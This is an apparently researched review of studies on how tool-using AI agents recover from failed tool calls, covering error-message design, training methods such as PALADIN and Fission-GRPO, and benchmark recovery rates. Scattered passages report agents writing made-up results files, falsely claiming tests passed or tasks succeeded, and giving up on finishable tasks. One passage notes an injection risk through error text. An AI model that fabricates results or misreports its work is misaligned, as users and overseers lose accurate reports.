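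Averaged over all models and errors, the smaller models did 3.9 percentage points better with the follow-up note than with the replacement note, and the larger ones did 5.3 points better. Nearly all of this gain came from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Without them, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points, and Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse with the follow-up note. Most models did equally well with either note, but the follow-up note is a sensible default for a developer who doesn't know which model will receive it.

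Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in six real sessions of Qwen Code, a coding agent, and tested a smaller and a larger model. With the follow-up note, the smaller model chose the right action in 55.6% of cases and the larger in 57.8%, both 34.4 points more than with the original form. With the replacement note, they reached 51.1% and 45.6%. The follow-up note's advantage over the replacement note was thus much smaller. For the larger model it was 12 points, which was statistically significant only when Woo and colleagues gave credit to responses that mixed the right call with others.

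### The note on public benchmarks

In the third study, Woo and colleagues built the follow-up note into an inference engine, the software that runs a model's weights. The engine has to detect a failure and identify its type from flags and error text, whereas in the earlier studies the researchers supplied the type.

On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, the note raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The table shows the two kinds of failure separately.

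| Models | Transient, without and with the note | Permanent, without and with the note |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8B | 2.7% → 28.3% | 48.3% → 51.0% |
| 32–70B | 45.0% → 55.0% | 51.0% → 62.0% |

Part of the gain comes from how closely the guidance matches the grading. ToolMaze's judge passes a run with a transient failure only if the model itself calls the failed tool at least twice. After a permanent failure in these simplest ToolMaze tasks, the judge rewards stopping, which the guidance for such failures also recommends.

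On Kraishan's 24 tasks, the note made no measurable difference for explicit errors (−1.1 and +0.5 points). Those tasks are long, and one better decision may not change the score when the grader compares only final states. The engine also gave no guidance about missing tools, because it classified that error as ambiguous.

The engine's rules gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none for the rest. Woo and colleagues compared the engine with a program that was given the type of every injected failure. This program put its guidance in the tool's result, usually the weaker position in the earlier studies, but still beat the engine by 16.8 and 18.5 points. Knowing the type of failure probably matters more than where the message goes, although the comparison varies both.

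A small experiment with Qwen Code suggests that the note can also reduce fabrication. The agent had to fetch data from a service that always refused access, write the results to a file and run tests. With the note, it reported the refusal in all 12 runs, made one request each time and never wrote a results file. Without the note, it wrote a made-up results file in 5 of 12 runs. A keyword check counted 7 of those 12 runs as honest reports, but Woo and colleagues read the messages and found that the agent had claimed the tests passed in one of the seven and left a made-up file behind in two. The experiment used only six tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

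The follow-up note also creates a security risk, because it moves text from a tool into a user message, and models tend to treat user messages as more authoritative than tool output. An attacker who controls the error text could put instructions in it.

### Why very small models repeat a failed call

Most of Woo and colleagues' models repeated calls too rarely after transient errors. Much smaller models have the opposite problem. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. He implanted a wrong call, such as one with a missing argument, and measured how likely the model was to write it again:

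gain = log P(call | before the attempt) − log P(call | after the attempt and its error message)

A positive gain means that the record of a failed call makes the model less likely to repeat it. The gain was negative for all six models. Gumaan compared the failed call with the right call and two other wrong ones, and found that the failed call's average probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. The gain per token was −1.03, so the odds of writing each token of the failed call again rose by a factor of *e*<sup>1.03</sup>, or 2.8.

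The probability after the failure varied widely between models, from 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.88 for the smallest model. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they produced an exact copy of the failed call in 19% of cases. Nearly all of these copies came from three models in the SmolLM2 family, and two of the other three models never produced one.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call. This alone produced 83% of the rise. The models were mostly copying text that was in front of them, and the error message did little to stop them. Changes to the message had correspondingly small effects:

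- A shorter error, or a longer one with a hint about the right argument, made no clear difference.
- An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no clear difference either.
- An error message that quoted the failed call made repetition more likely.
- A short description of the failure in place of the call removed 76% of the effect.

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks.

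| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error | 42% | 31% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% |
| Deleted the call and its error | 33% | 80% |
| Kept the call but blocked the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% |

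Deleting the failure backfired because it restored the exact conversation that had led to the bad call. The model always produced its most likely continuation, so it made the same call again. Woo and colleagues avoided this by replacing each failed call they removed with a note.

Less repetition did not lead to more completed tasks. Blocking repeats left the success rate unchanged, while the plain instruction not to repeat raised it despite having no clear effect on repetition. Gumaan declines to explain this, which is reasonable given that the experiment used one tiny model and 24 tasks. The model also wrote ordinary prose in 18% of the places where it should have written a call, a problem that no change to the error record would fix.

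The effect seems to reverse in larger models. Woo and colleagues calculated the same gain for most of their own models, which start at 3 billion parameters. It averaged +0.45 per token for the smaller group and +0.52 for the larger, although the record still made repetition more likely in about 12% of cases. Hiding failed calls may therefore help a model with 500 million parameters but not one with 30 billion. After a transient error, the right response is to repeat the failed call, so a model that avoids it makes a mistake.

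### Listing the valid alternatives

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared four kinds of feedback in 50 small text-adventure games. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran the plan and rejected any impossible command. The model had four attempts per game.

In one game the plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The least detailed feedback was only that this command was not admissible. The most detailed feedback also named the rejected command, `open chest`, and listed 12 commands that would work at that point, including one to take the spork from the chest. The model used that information to win on its next attempt.

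| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same information in labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Most of the gain comes from the list of alternatives, and the format hardly matters. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen with the plain error won 4 games whether it had four attempts or eight, so more attempts did not make up for the missing list.

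These results fit *ToolCritic*, where full feedback helped and feedback on the error alone did not. But in a game with a dozen legal moves, listing them nearly gives the model the answer. An airline's server can list the three values `cabin` accepts, but not the date the customer wants. Woo and colleagues also cite *LAST-CQ* (2026), a study of agents that write database queries, in which raw database errors worked about as well as feedback that drew on the database's structure. A list of alternatives probably helps most when there are few of them and the model can't work them out from the error.

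Gumaan's finding that hints had no clear effect doesn't contradict this. He measured the probability of the failed call in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, while Ray and Goyal measured success in the whole game with much larger models.

### Advice that the agent can't carry out

Many tool servers return error messages written for human programmers. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Of these, 949 suggest a next step, and half of those steps depend on information about the caller that the server can't access. For login problems, 62 of 67 suggestions involve a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page, so an agent that can only call tools can't follow them.

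Xu and Wu then replayed tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and let five OpenAI models continue from the same point with different messages about the failure. They created 24 scenarios for each of seven kinds of failure. When the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing argument, the message changed the recovery rate by at most 4 points. The agent could see what it had written and fix it. The wording mattered for the other three kinds of failure. The table gives the average recovery rate across the five models.

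| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a step written for people | Cause and the tool to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 45% (a terminal command) | 84% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 6% ("Wait before retrying.") | 88% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 28% ("Please re-authorize to continue.") | 53% |

The expired login is the clearest case. The agent had a login tool and had used the credentials earlier in the conversation. Most agents logged in again when the error message gave only the cause, but many stopped when it also mentioned a terminal command. The success rate fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 69 for GPT-6 Astra, from 75% to 6%. In 48 of its 68 unsuccessful runs with this message, Astra left the user to fix the problem.

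Xu and Wu attribute the larger loss to newer models following written instructions more closely. That is plausible, although their smallest GPT-6 model lost only 26 points. The command, `reddit-mcp-buddy --auth`, may also have confused the models because it belongs to a Reddit server, while the tool that failed in the example Xu and Wu print creates support tickets.

The rate-limit result is weaker evidence of good recovery. In this test the limit vanished immediately, so a call with no wait succeeded. Agents did far better when the message was "Operation failed." than when it gave the true cause, because the vague message gave them no reason to wait or stop. A real server would have rejected many of those calls, and an agent without a clock has some reason to stop and tell the user. The missing-permission result has the same weakness, because in this test the error disappeared after a second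 login. Both results show that agents tend to follow the error message, which isn't always the right thing to do.

Stopping is often right in practice too, because the server offered a tool that could have made the repair in only 12 of the 62 login cases. In the other 50, an agent limited to the server's tools has to ask the user.

For developers who can't change other people's servers, Xu and Wu tested a filter, a small model that deletes the suggested step from the error message before the agent reads it. This brought recovery from an expired login back up to 82%. They didn't test the filter on the other failures, where deleting a good suggestion could prevent recovery, because agents that read only the cause recovered from 5% of rate limits and none of the missing permissions.

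### A recovery plan in the agent's reasoning

Advice can also go into the agent's own thoughts. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called ReIn (Reasoning Inception). At every turn, a second language model checks the conversation against a list of known problems. If it finds one, it writes a recovery plan, and the harness inserts the plan as a thought before the agent chooses its next action. The agent's weights and system prompt stay the same.

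Kim and colleagues tested ReIn on simulated airline and retail conversations in which the user had asked for something ambiguous or unsupported. The plan was to file an internal error report or hand the user over to a person. They report that ReIn substantially improved task success and worked better than changing the prompt. Since the errors came from users, this is only indirect evidence about failed tool calls. Placing the plan in the model's own thoughts may also be risky. The experiments on role labels found that models rarely challenge false claims there, so an agent might follow a mistaken plan as readily as a correct one.

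### AgentFaultBench: advice against a neutral reminder

A message after a failure can help because it contains useful advice or because it gives the agent another chance. *AgentFaultBench* separates these effects by comparing advice with a neutral reminder. Gupta ran agents built with two common frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, on a private copy of GitLab, a real application for storing code and tracking issues. In each task, the agent had to read several files, look through the existing issues, create one new issue, write a report, check the result and send a reply in a fixed format.

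Gupta injected five kinds of failure and also ran every task without one:

- a one-second rate limit on creating issues
- a five-second rate limit on changes
- a server error that rejected the first three changes
- a forged confirmation that the final check had passed
- a loss of permission partway through, which made the task impossible to complete

The grading has two levels. A correct final state means that the new issue and report are right and everything else is intact. For full success, the agent must also do the reading, make a genuine final check and give a valid reply. In the 32 completed GPT-4.1 runs with the neutral reminder and no failure, the agent always reached the correct state but achieved full success only 17 times, because it skipped required steps.

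When an agent tried to finish with steps missing, the harness sent either a neutral reminder or advice. The reminder said that the agent could take another turn and keep or change its answer. The advice listed the unfinished steps, some prohibitions and how long to wait, and ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." The agent could infer from the timing of either message that something was wrong.

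The main study had 1,944 planned runs, including some with an older form of guidance. The table gives full success and the difference within matched pairs of runs. The last column shows how far the difference could move if the missing outcomes all went one way or the other.

| Model | Neutral reminder | Advice | Difference (points) | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 142 of 216 | 124 of 216 | −8.33 | −8.33 |
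| GPT-4.1 mini | 104 of 212 | 101 of 210 | 0.00 | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67 of 200 | 73 of 198 | +1.06 | −4.63 to +11.11 |

It is unclear from the study whether the advice helped or hurt the two GPT-4.1 models, but it hurt GPT-4o mini. In 20 pairs, the agent succeeded with the reminder and failed with the advice, and all 20 involved a rate limit of one or five seconds. Each time, after receiving the advice, the agent called none of the six tools still available and reported that the rate limit had kept it from finishing. When a message followed a rate limit, 45 of 47 runs succeeded with the reminder and 25 of 45 with the advice.

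The instruction to "report incomplete" seems the most likely cause, since the agent did exactly that. But the list of steps or the prohibitions could also have discouraged it, and a small follow-up with parts of the message did not show which was responsible. The tasks also came from only three storylines. When Gupta treated each storyline as one observation, the result for GPT-4o mini was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.25).

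### Newer models and better advice

The earlier advice also harmed a newer model. In a separate study of 1,512 runs, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with the advice in 17 of 215 pairs and better in none, a loss of 7.91 points. All 17 losses came after bursts of server errors, so this model also performed best when the message contained the least information.

Gupta then revised the recovery policy so that the harness handled some failures automatically and the advice included facts from the harness's record of what had run. Across three familiar tasks and eight conditions, the advice raised GPT-4o mini's correct final states from 72 to 82 out of 96. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did not improve, because they already completed every observed recoverable case with the neutral reminder.

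On six new tasks of the same type, GPT-4o mini reached the correct state in 142 of 192 runs with the reminder and 161 with the revised advice. This difference doesn't show that better wording helps, because the revised advice also contained information that the agent lacked. In some cases, GitLab had created an issue but the reply to the agent was lost, and the advice could supply the issue number because the harness had it. Removing issue numbers from the advice hardly changed the results (47 of 48 runs succeeded without them and 46 of 48 with them), but the advice still contained the other facts.

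The prompts in *AgentFaultBench* contain the exact text of the issue and the report, so the benchmark tests whether an agent carries out a procedure, not whether it can do office work. No human checked the grades. A second grading program agreed with the first on all 1,879 outcomes that both could judge, but it used the same saved data, so it would not catch mistakes in how the data were collected. The results are good evidence that reasonable-looking advice can reduce success, but weak evidence of how often it would do so in other settings.

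### What protocols and frameworks do with a failed call

Most agent software marks a failed call with a flag, called `is_error` in Anthropic's format and `isError` in MCP. The flag doesn't include the information that helped most in these experiments. Adobe's documentation for one of its products uses `isError` for missing arguments, insufficient permission and database failures, which call for different responses. Woo and colleagues cite Mehan's (2026) audit of MCP servers, in which structured fields identified 18 of 21 failures but never gave the cause or a way to fix it.

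Several frameworks add their own handling, which Woo and colleagues surveyed in October 2026:

| Software | What it does after a failed call |
|---|---|
| Google's Agent Development Kit | An optional plugin retries up to three times and asks the model to reflect on the error |
| LangChain | Optional components handle the error or retry the call |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | A function that the developer can replace turns the error into a message for the model |
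| Claude Code | A script written by the user can add information after the failure |

They found no controlled evaluation of any of these features, so the evidence for them comes from experiments on similar techniques.

Some evidence supports automatic retries. In an earlier experiment by Gupta, one automatic retry raised GPT-4o mini's full successes on rate-limited tasks from 21 to 46 out of 48, and the neutral reminder did equally well. The retry did not help that model when the server rejected the first three changes. Li found that retries the harness hides from the model can also duplicate writes.

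The evidence for reflection prompts is more mixed. Guidance that correctly identified the kind of error helped most of the models Woo and colleagues tested, but the advice Gupta tested made GPT-4o mini and GPT-6.1 Sol give up on tasks they could have finished. An error handler that gives the same encouragement after every failure will sometimes be wrong.

Woo and colleagues suggest that the software running the tool should label the kind of failure, since it has the most information about what happened, and that the inference engine should deliver the message in whatever form suits the model. They have not tested this combination. For tools that change something, the label would also have to indicate whether a second call is safe. Their engine cannot check this, and they recommend limiting its retry advice to calls that only read data or that a service can safely receive twice.

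## Training models to recover from failed calls

Rewriting an error message helps only the agents that receive the new message. A developer who controls the model can instead train it on failed calls so that it responds better to any error message.

### What successful examples leave out

Developers often teach tool use by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict recorded examples of good behaviour. If every call in those examples works, the model practises writing calls but never practises reading an error and deciding what to do next. Tsui gave a similar explanation for the blind spot in text, where polished example answers contain few corrections.

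The poor CriticTool scores of models with extra tool training are weak evidence for this explanation, because that training may have damaged their general abilities. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison, since one of its baselines is an agent trained on successful runs from ToolBench, a large collection of recorded tool use. On a test that mixes working and failing tools, this training raised Gemma 3 12B's task success from 23.6% to 57.4%, but its recovery rate only from 23.8% to 32.8%. Qwen2.5-14B's task success rose from 37.5% to 60.4%, while its recovery rate fell from 37.7% to 33.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's recovery rate, however, rose from 21.8% to 49.2%, so training on successful runs can sometimes help models recover. Larger models may not solve the problem either, since Zhu and colleagues found that recovery improves more slowly with model size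 than success on clean tasks does.

### PALADIN: failures with written recoveries

PALADIN adds failures to the training examples and gives the model further help at run time. It has four steps:

1. A program takes a ToolBench task and makes a tool fail at a chosen point, for example with a timeout, a broken response or a refused permission.
2. The program cuts the run at the first failure. GPT-5 receives the task, the tools, the error and a dictionary of recovery strategies, and writes the rest of the run. It marks each corrective step with "Recovery:" and ends with an answer or an explanation of why the task failed.
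3. The model trains on about 50,000 runs, 80% with recoveries and 20% without failures. The method, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.
4. When a tool fails at run time, the software finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures, and the agent carries out the recovery action stored with it.

The training objective gives extra weight to recovery:

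*L* = *L*<sub>SFT</sub> + *λL*<sub>rec</sub>

The first term is the usual prediction error on the example runs. The second is the same error measured only on the text after "Recovery:" markers, and *λ* sets its weight. Vuddanti and colleagues say that models trained on failures without the written recoveries tended to retry once and rarely learned to switch tools, but they give no figures for this.

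The table shows recovery rates on PaladinEval, the paper's own benchmark. In the critic column, a second model checks each of the agent's calls and chooses from a prepared list of recovery actions, available 70% of the time.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on successes | With a critic | PALADIN without retrieval | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
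| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

PALADIN also made agents more honest. Llama-3.1-8B falsely claimed success after 82.4% of failures before training and 19.3% with PALADIN.

But much of the improvement comes from retrieving stored recoveries rather than from training. Without retrieval, recovery rates fell by 15 to 31 points, and all four models did worse than agents with a critic and a prepared list. Llama did no better than it did after training on successes alone. According to one figure caption, the test without retrieval used unseen kinds of failure, so the results with and without retrieval may not be strictly comparable. Still, the pattern fits Tian and colleagues' finding on ToolBench-X that telling an agent what was wrong helped far more than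 giving it extra attempts.

### How far to trust PALADIN's results

The test failures closely resemble the training failures, since both come from the same seven classes. GPT-5 also wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the runs against guidelines that list the expected recovery strategies. A high score therefore partly measures how well a model has learned GPT-5's preferred responses.

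Vuddanti and colleagues claim that PALADIN keeps 95.2% of its recovery performance on unfamiliar tools. They also describe a test with errors absent from the dictionary, but the recovery rates they report for it (79.8%, 89.7%, 94.7% and 96.1%) are exactly the PaladinEval rates in the table. A separate, harder test would be unlikely to produce the same four rates, so these figures can't show that recovery transfers to new failures.

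A second benchmark, ToolReflectEval, has a similar problem. For Gemma, Qwen and AM-Thinking, 14 of the 15 ToolReflectEval recovery rates equal 0.96 times the corresponding PaladinEval rate, to two decimal places. Independent measurements would almost never produce this pattern. Until someone explains it or reproduces the results, ToolReflectEval doesn't count as confirmation, and the other figures deserve caution too.

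The recovery dictionary also contains steps that few agents could carry out. Its steps for a persistent login error are to synchronise the system clock and regenerate credentials, and a simulated tool returns "System time synchronized; no IP blocks detected." An airline agent has no tool for these steps. Xu and Wu found that advice written for people can stop an agent from using the tools it has, and training on such advice could teach a model to pretend to have followed it.

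PaladinEval includes runs without failures, but Vuddanti and colleagues don't report them separately, so it is unknown whether PALADIN harms performance when tools work. They also don't give separate results for silent failures, although their simulator can produce them. Judging by its efficiency scores, Gemma averages 3.2 steps per task with PALADIN, compared with 2.1 without the training, which is reasonable if the extra step is a needed retry.

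### Fission-GRPO: learning from the model's own failures

PALADIN trains a model on failures that a program produces, so the model may practise on errors it would never make. Fission-GRPO, a method published in January 2026, trains the model on its own failed attempts.

The method builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a grader rewards each attempt, and training compares each reward with the others in the group:

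advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes four attempts to change the flight on reservation ZFA04Y, and only a correct call earns a reward.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the right call | 1 | +1.73 |
| Sends `booking_id` instead of `reservation_id` | 0 | −0.58 |
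| Sends `booking_id` instead of `reservation_id` | 0 | −0.58 |
| Invents `change_flight` | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right call gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73. If these attempts end at the first error, the model learns to avoid `booking_id` but gets no practice at recovering after sending it. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

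Fission-GRPO keeps a failed call in the conversation, adds diagnostic feedback, such as a note that `reservation_id` is missing, and has the model continue from there several times. If two of four continuations send the right call, the average reward is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures. The model therefore learns which responses to its error work, even if all the original attempts failed.

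The published results include gains in overall accuracy as well as recovery, which suggests that a model can practise recovery without getting worse at the rest of the task. But a model trained with clear diagnoses may do worse when a real server returns only "request failed". The method also needs some way to identify failures, and a server's error messages will reveal the mistake with `booking_id` but not the one in a valid call for 21 December.

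*SENTINEL* (2026) examines the model's failed runs for specific weaknesses and generates training tasks that target them. A fixed set of tasks can become less useful as the model improves, because it may no longer expose the mistakes the model still makes.

### How many failures to add

Adding more failures during training does not always help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which any call could randomly return a message that the tool was unavailable. Low failure rates had little effect on the final success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model, but at a rate of 10%, the model learned more slowly and less steadily.

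This is probably because random failures make rewards less informative. One attempt may score higher than another only because its tools happened to work, and training then rewards luck. PALADIN can use far more failures because each one comes with a written recovery. The 10% figure comes from a small model and one kind of error, so it isn't a general limit.

### Training critique and repair as separate skills

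Because critique and repair don't always go together, several methods make critique a distinct part of training.

*ReGRPO* (2026) builds training examples from a failed action, its result, a reflection on the cause and the corrected action. GPT-4o writes the reflections by default. The agent can choose to reflect, as a separate step, before it tries again. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* uses a similar sequence of wrong call, reflection and corrected call, and combines supervised examples with reinforcement learning. Its method improved error repair and success on BFCL v3's multi-turn tasks, and reduced redundant calls.

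These methods still train critique alongside repair. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) separates them more sharply:

1. The model attempts a task. If it succeeds, training moves on.
2. If it fails, the model writes a reflection on what may have gone wrong.
3. The model tries again with the reflection in the conversation.
4. If the second attempt succeeds, training rewards only the words of the reflection and not the corrected answer.

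The aim is to teach the model to write useful reflections in general instead of memorising answers to particular tasks. But a successful retry doesn't prove the reflection was accurate, because the model may have fixed its mistake for another reason or got lucky. The method also depends on an automatic check of each attempt. For tool calls, the paper suggests checking whether the call returned a valid response, which the booking for 21 December would pass.

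*CAST* trains two models and targets wrong calls that a server would accept, such as a refund for the wrong purchase. It uses the outcomes of whole tasks to work out which actions were valid and why. A critique model learns from these explanations, and developers then use it to build training data for the model that acts. Using task outcomes is closer to what silent failures require, because a wrong refund spoils the outcome even when the tool reports success.

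CAST's results use pass^4, the chance that an agent succeeds in all four attempts at a task. This is a demanding measure, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a pass^4 of only 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. After training with CAST, models from the Qwen3 family beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B by more than 10% on retail tasks. They improved by a further 9% on telehealth tasks, which is evidence that the training transfers to a field it didn't cover. These scores don't show how much better the agents became at recovery, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes also scores higher.

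### Transfer to unfamiliar failures

A model's own errors should resemble its later errors more closely than errors generated by fixed rules. *ToolReflection* (Polyakov, Alimova and colleagues, 2025) trains models on their own errors, paired with corrections. Overall success rose by 25.4% on a set of tasks outside the training distribution, by 56.2% on a harder version of that set, and by only 4% on a third set, which requires several steps. Teaching a model to fix a single call seems to be much easier than teaching it to complete a task in which several calls may go wrong.

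*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* provides weaker evidence of transfer because the same program created its training and test examples by breaking correct calls in a few fixed ways. The two sets don't overlap, but a model could still learn to recognise the program's patterns. The paper acknowledges that real agents also face partial outages, noisy results and tools that change over time, and that much larger models may benefit less.

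*Agent-Reflex* (2026) bases its training failures on observed errors. It ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510 (14%) were errors. It sorted the errors into eight families by form and injected them into practice tasks, using rare families about as often as common ones so that the model could learn from the rare ones. These errors should be more realistic than invented ones, but a collection of results already recognised as errors will contain few silent failures.

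The most direct way to test whether training transfers to new kinds of failure is to leave one kind out. According to *Bench2Robust*, RobustBench-TC leaves out failed tool responses, training models on other disturbances and then making the first call of every test run fail. This prevents a model from memorising the test failure, but the test doesn't show how the model would handle a failure later in a task, when some changes have already gone through.

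### Training for silent failures

At least one laboratory, the Chinese company Meituan, says it trains its models on faulty tools. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with ambiguous user instructions and with tools that fail, give inconsistent responses or return partial results. Training begins with mild problems and adds harder and more varied ones as the model improves. The gradual increase may avoid the instability that frequent random failures cause.

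Meituan measured robustness as the difference in performance between perfect and imperfect versions of the same task. Training that included imperfect tasks produced similar or slightly better scores on standard benchmarks than training on clean tasks alone, and much better scores under imperfect conditions. This is the most direct evidence here that a model can learn to handle failures without getting worse at using working tools, although it comes from Meituan's own tests.

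Inconsistent and partial results can be silent failures, so LongCat may have learned to notice some of them. But the overall gain could come mostly from explicit errors, which are easier to learn from. Testing LongCat on ToolMaze's silent failures, with and without this training, would help show whether it learned to notice them.

In the evidence so far, outside checks have worked better on silent failures. Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor requires no training, and besides its gains on ToolMaze, it raised completion of τ-bench's retail tasks by 14 and 12 points for two DeepSeek models. It helped only when a result contained an impossible category, such as an order status that doesn't exist. When an order's payments no longer matched its prices, the monitor's warning had no measurable effect on task completion.

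## Recorded runs, live services and incidents

In nearly all the tests so far, an evaluator wrote or caused the error. These tests show how an agent responds to a given problem, but its reliability in real use also depends on how often errors arise on their own and how many of them it fixes.

### How often calls go wrong

In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured error rates call by call. Each task is a chain of up to eight calls. At every step, the model receives a number, picks a tool based on whether the number is odd or even, and passes the number to that tool. The tool returns a new number, computed with a formula the model can't see. The model got a correct history before every call in one condition and continued from its own earlier calls in the other. The table gives the share of correct calls for Llama-3.1-8B.

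| Calls in the task | After a correct history | After its own history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% |

In the six-call tasks, the model's own earlier mistakes lowered its accuracy by 69% relative to its accuracy with a correct history. But this drop is weak evidence of how the model behaves after a mistake, because the scoring compares every call with a single correct chain. After choosing one wrong tool, the model has a number that isn't in that chain and no way to work out the right one. None of the 869 calls made after a mistake matched the chain. As Noorain and colleagues point out, a model that corrects a fifth of its mistakes would get the same score as one that corrects none. Other benchmarks that compare calls with a fixed reference may have the same problem.

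They then rescored the saved answers, giving credit for any call that was right for the number the model actually had. On this measure, accuracy after a mistake was 15% lower for Llama-3.1-8B and 32% lower for another small model, although both estimates are very uncertain.

Error rates differ so much between models that no single figure represents agents in general. Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 calls, so its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. Each call had one argument, which the model only had to copy, so error rates with real tools could be higher.

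### How many natural errors agents repair

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that use websites and desktop programs. They found 1,403 errors, and the agents repaired 725 of them (52%) without help. In one run, an agent looking for a Delta flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem at the next step and reopened Delta's site three steps later.

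In 172 of the 725 repairs, nothing in the run showed the agent recognising the error. Chen and colleagues saw similar corrections without acknowledgement in text.

The repair rate was 55% in the desktop and browser tasks of OSWorld, a benchmark for computer use, and 33% in a separate set of web tasks. Different models ran the two sets, and the web records contain no screenshots, so some repairs may have left no evidence. Three researchers checked every label, but they could see the labels that two language models had proposed. Most of the errors were wrong clicks, wrong entries or wasted steps in a graphical interface, so the overall rate of 52% is only a rough guide to how often models repair tool-calling errors.

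Some of these repairs may be luck. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested this by giving agents the same command-line tasks again. It reports that only 52.4% of an ordinary agent's repairs still held on the second encounter with a task, and 42.9% on the third.

Agents in a team can also correct one another, but this seems to be less common than correcting their own errors. In the multi-agent runs in *MASIF* (2026), the agent that made a local error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in 14.3%. A managing agent stepped in in 9.8% of cases, and another team member made up for the error in 1.4%. These rates aren't comparable with Duan and colleagues' 52%, partly because *MASIF* classes mechanical retries and lucky escapes separately as trivial cases.

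### Collections of failed runs

Most collections of labelled errors contain only failed runs. The dataset in ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* has 200 failed runs: 100 from simulated household tasks, 50 from general assistant tasks and 50 from online shopping. *AgentDebug*, the accompanying paper, sorts the errors into memory, reflection, planning, action and system errors. It also reports that feedback on the root cause raised task success by a relative 26%, which is consistent with the effect of hints in ToolBench-X.

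A collection of failed runs can't show how often agents recover from errors, because it mostly leaves out the runs in which they did. *Aegis* (2025), which classifies 142 failed runs, excludes errors that the agent corrected and that didn't affect the outcome. An agent that fixes nine errors in ten could therefore produce a similar collection to one that fixes none.

Failed runs show how an unrepaired error spreads. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failures back to their origin and found a median of five recorded stages between the original error and its visible symptom. In part of the data, fabricated facts surfaced after a median of 5 steps, and misreadings of tool results or other observations after 8.5, though there were only ten cases of the latter. Of the 95 runs, 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer, so the user usually received an answer that could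 be mistaken for a correct one.

The same study found that 90% of the failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, contained evidence against the error that the agents did not use. This resembles the ignored records in SSCBench, but an annotator who knows a run failed can recognise such evidence much more easily than an agent can during the task.

### Tests on live services

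*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks using 36 real MCP servers. The servers produce their own rate limits, temporary errors and mismatched formats, so the test needs no injected failures. A language model checks the final answer against a list of facts, and a run passes if the answer covers at least 75% of them. An automatic diagnosis then assigns one main cause to each failed run.

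Across all models, failed error recovery was the main cause of 10.3% of about 6,900 failures. Since about a third of all runs failed, this is about 3.6% of runs. The last column below gives this share of runs for individual models.

| Model | Tasks passed | Failed recovery, share of failures | Failed recovery, share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
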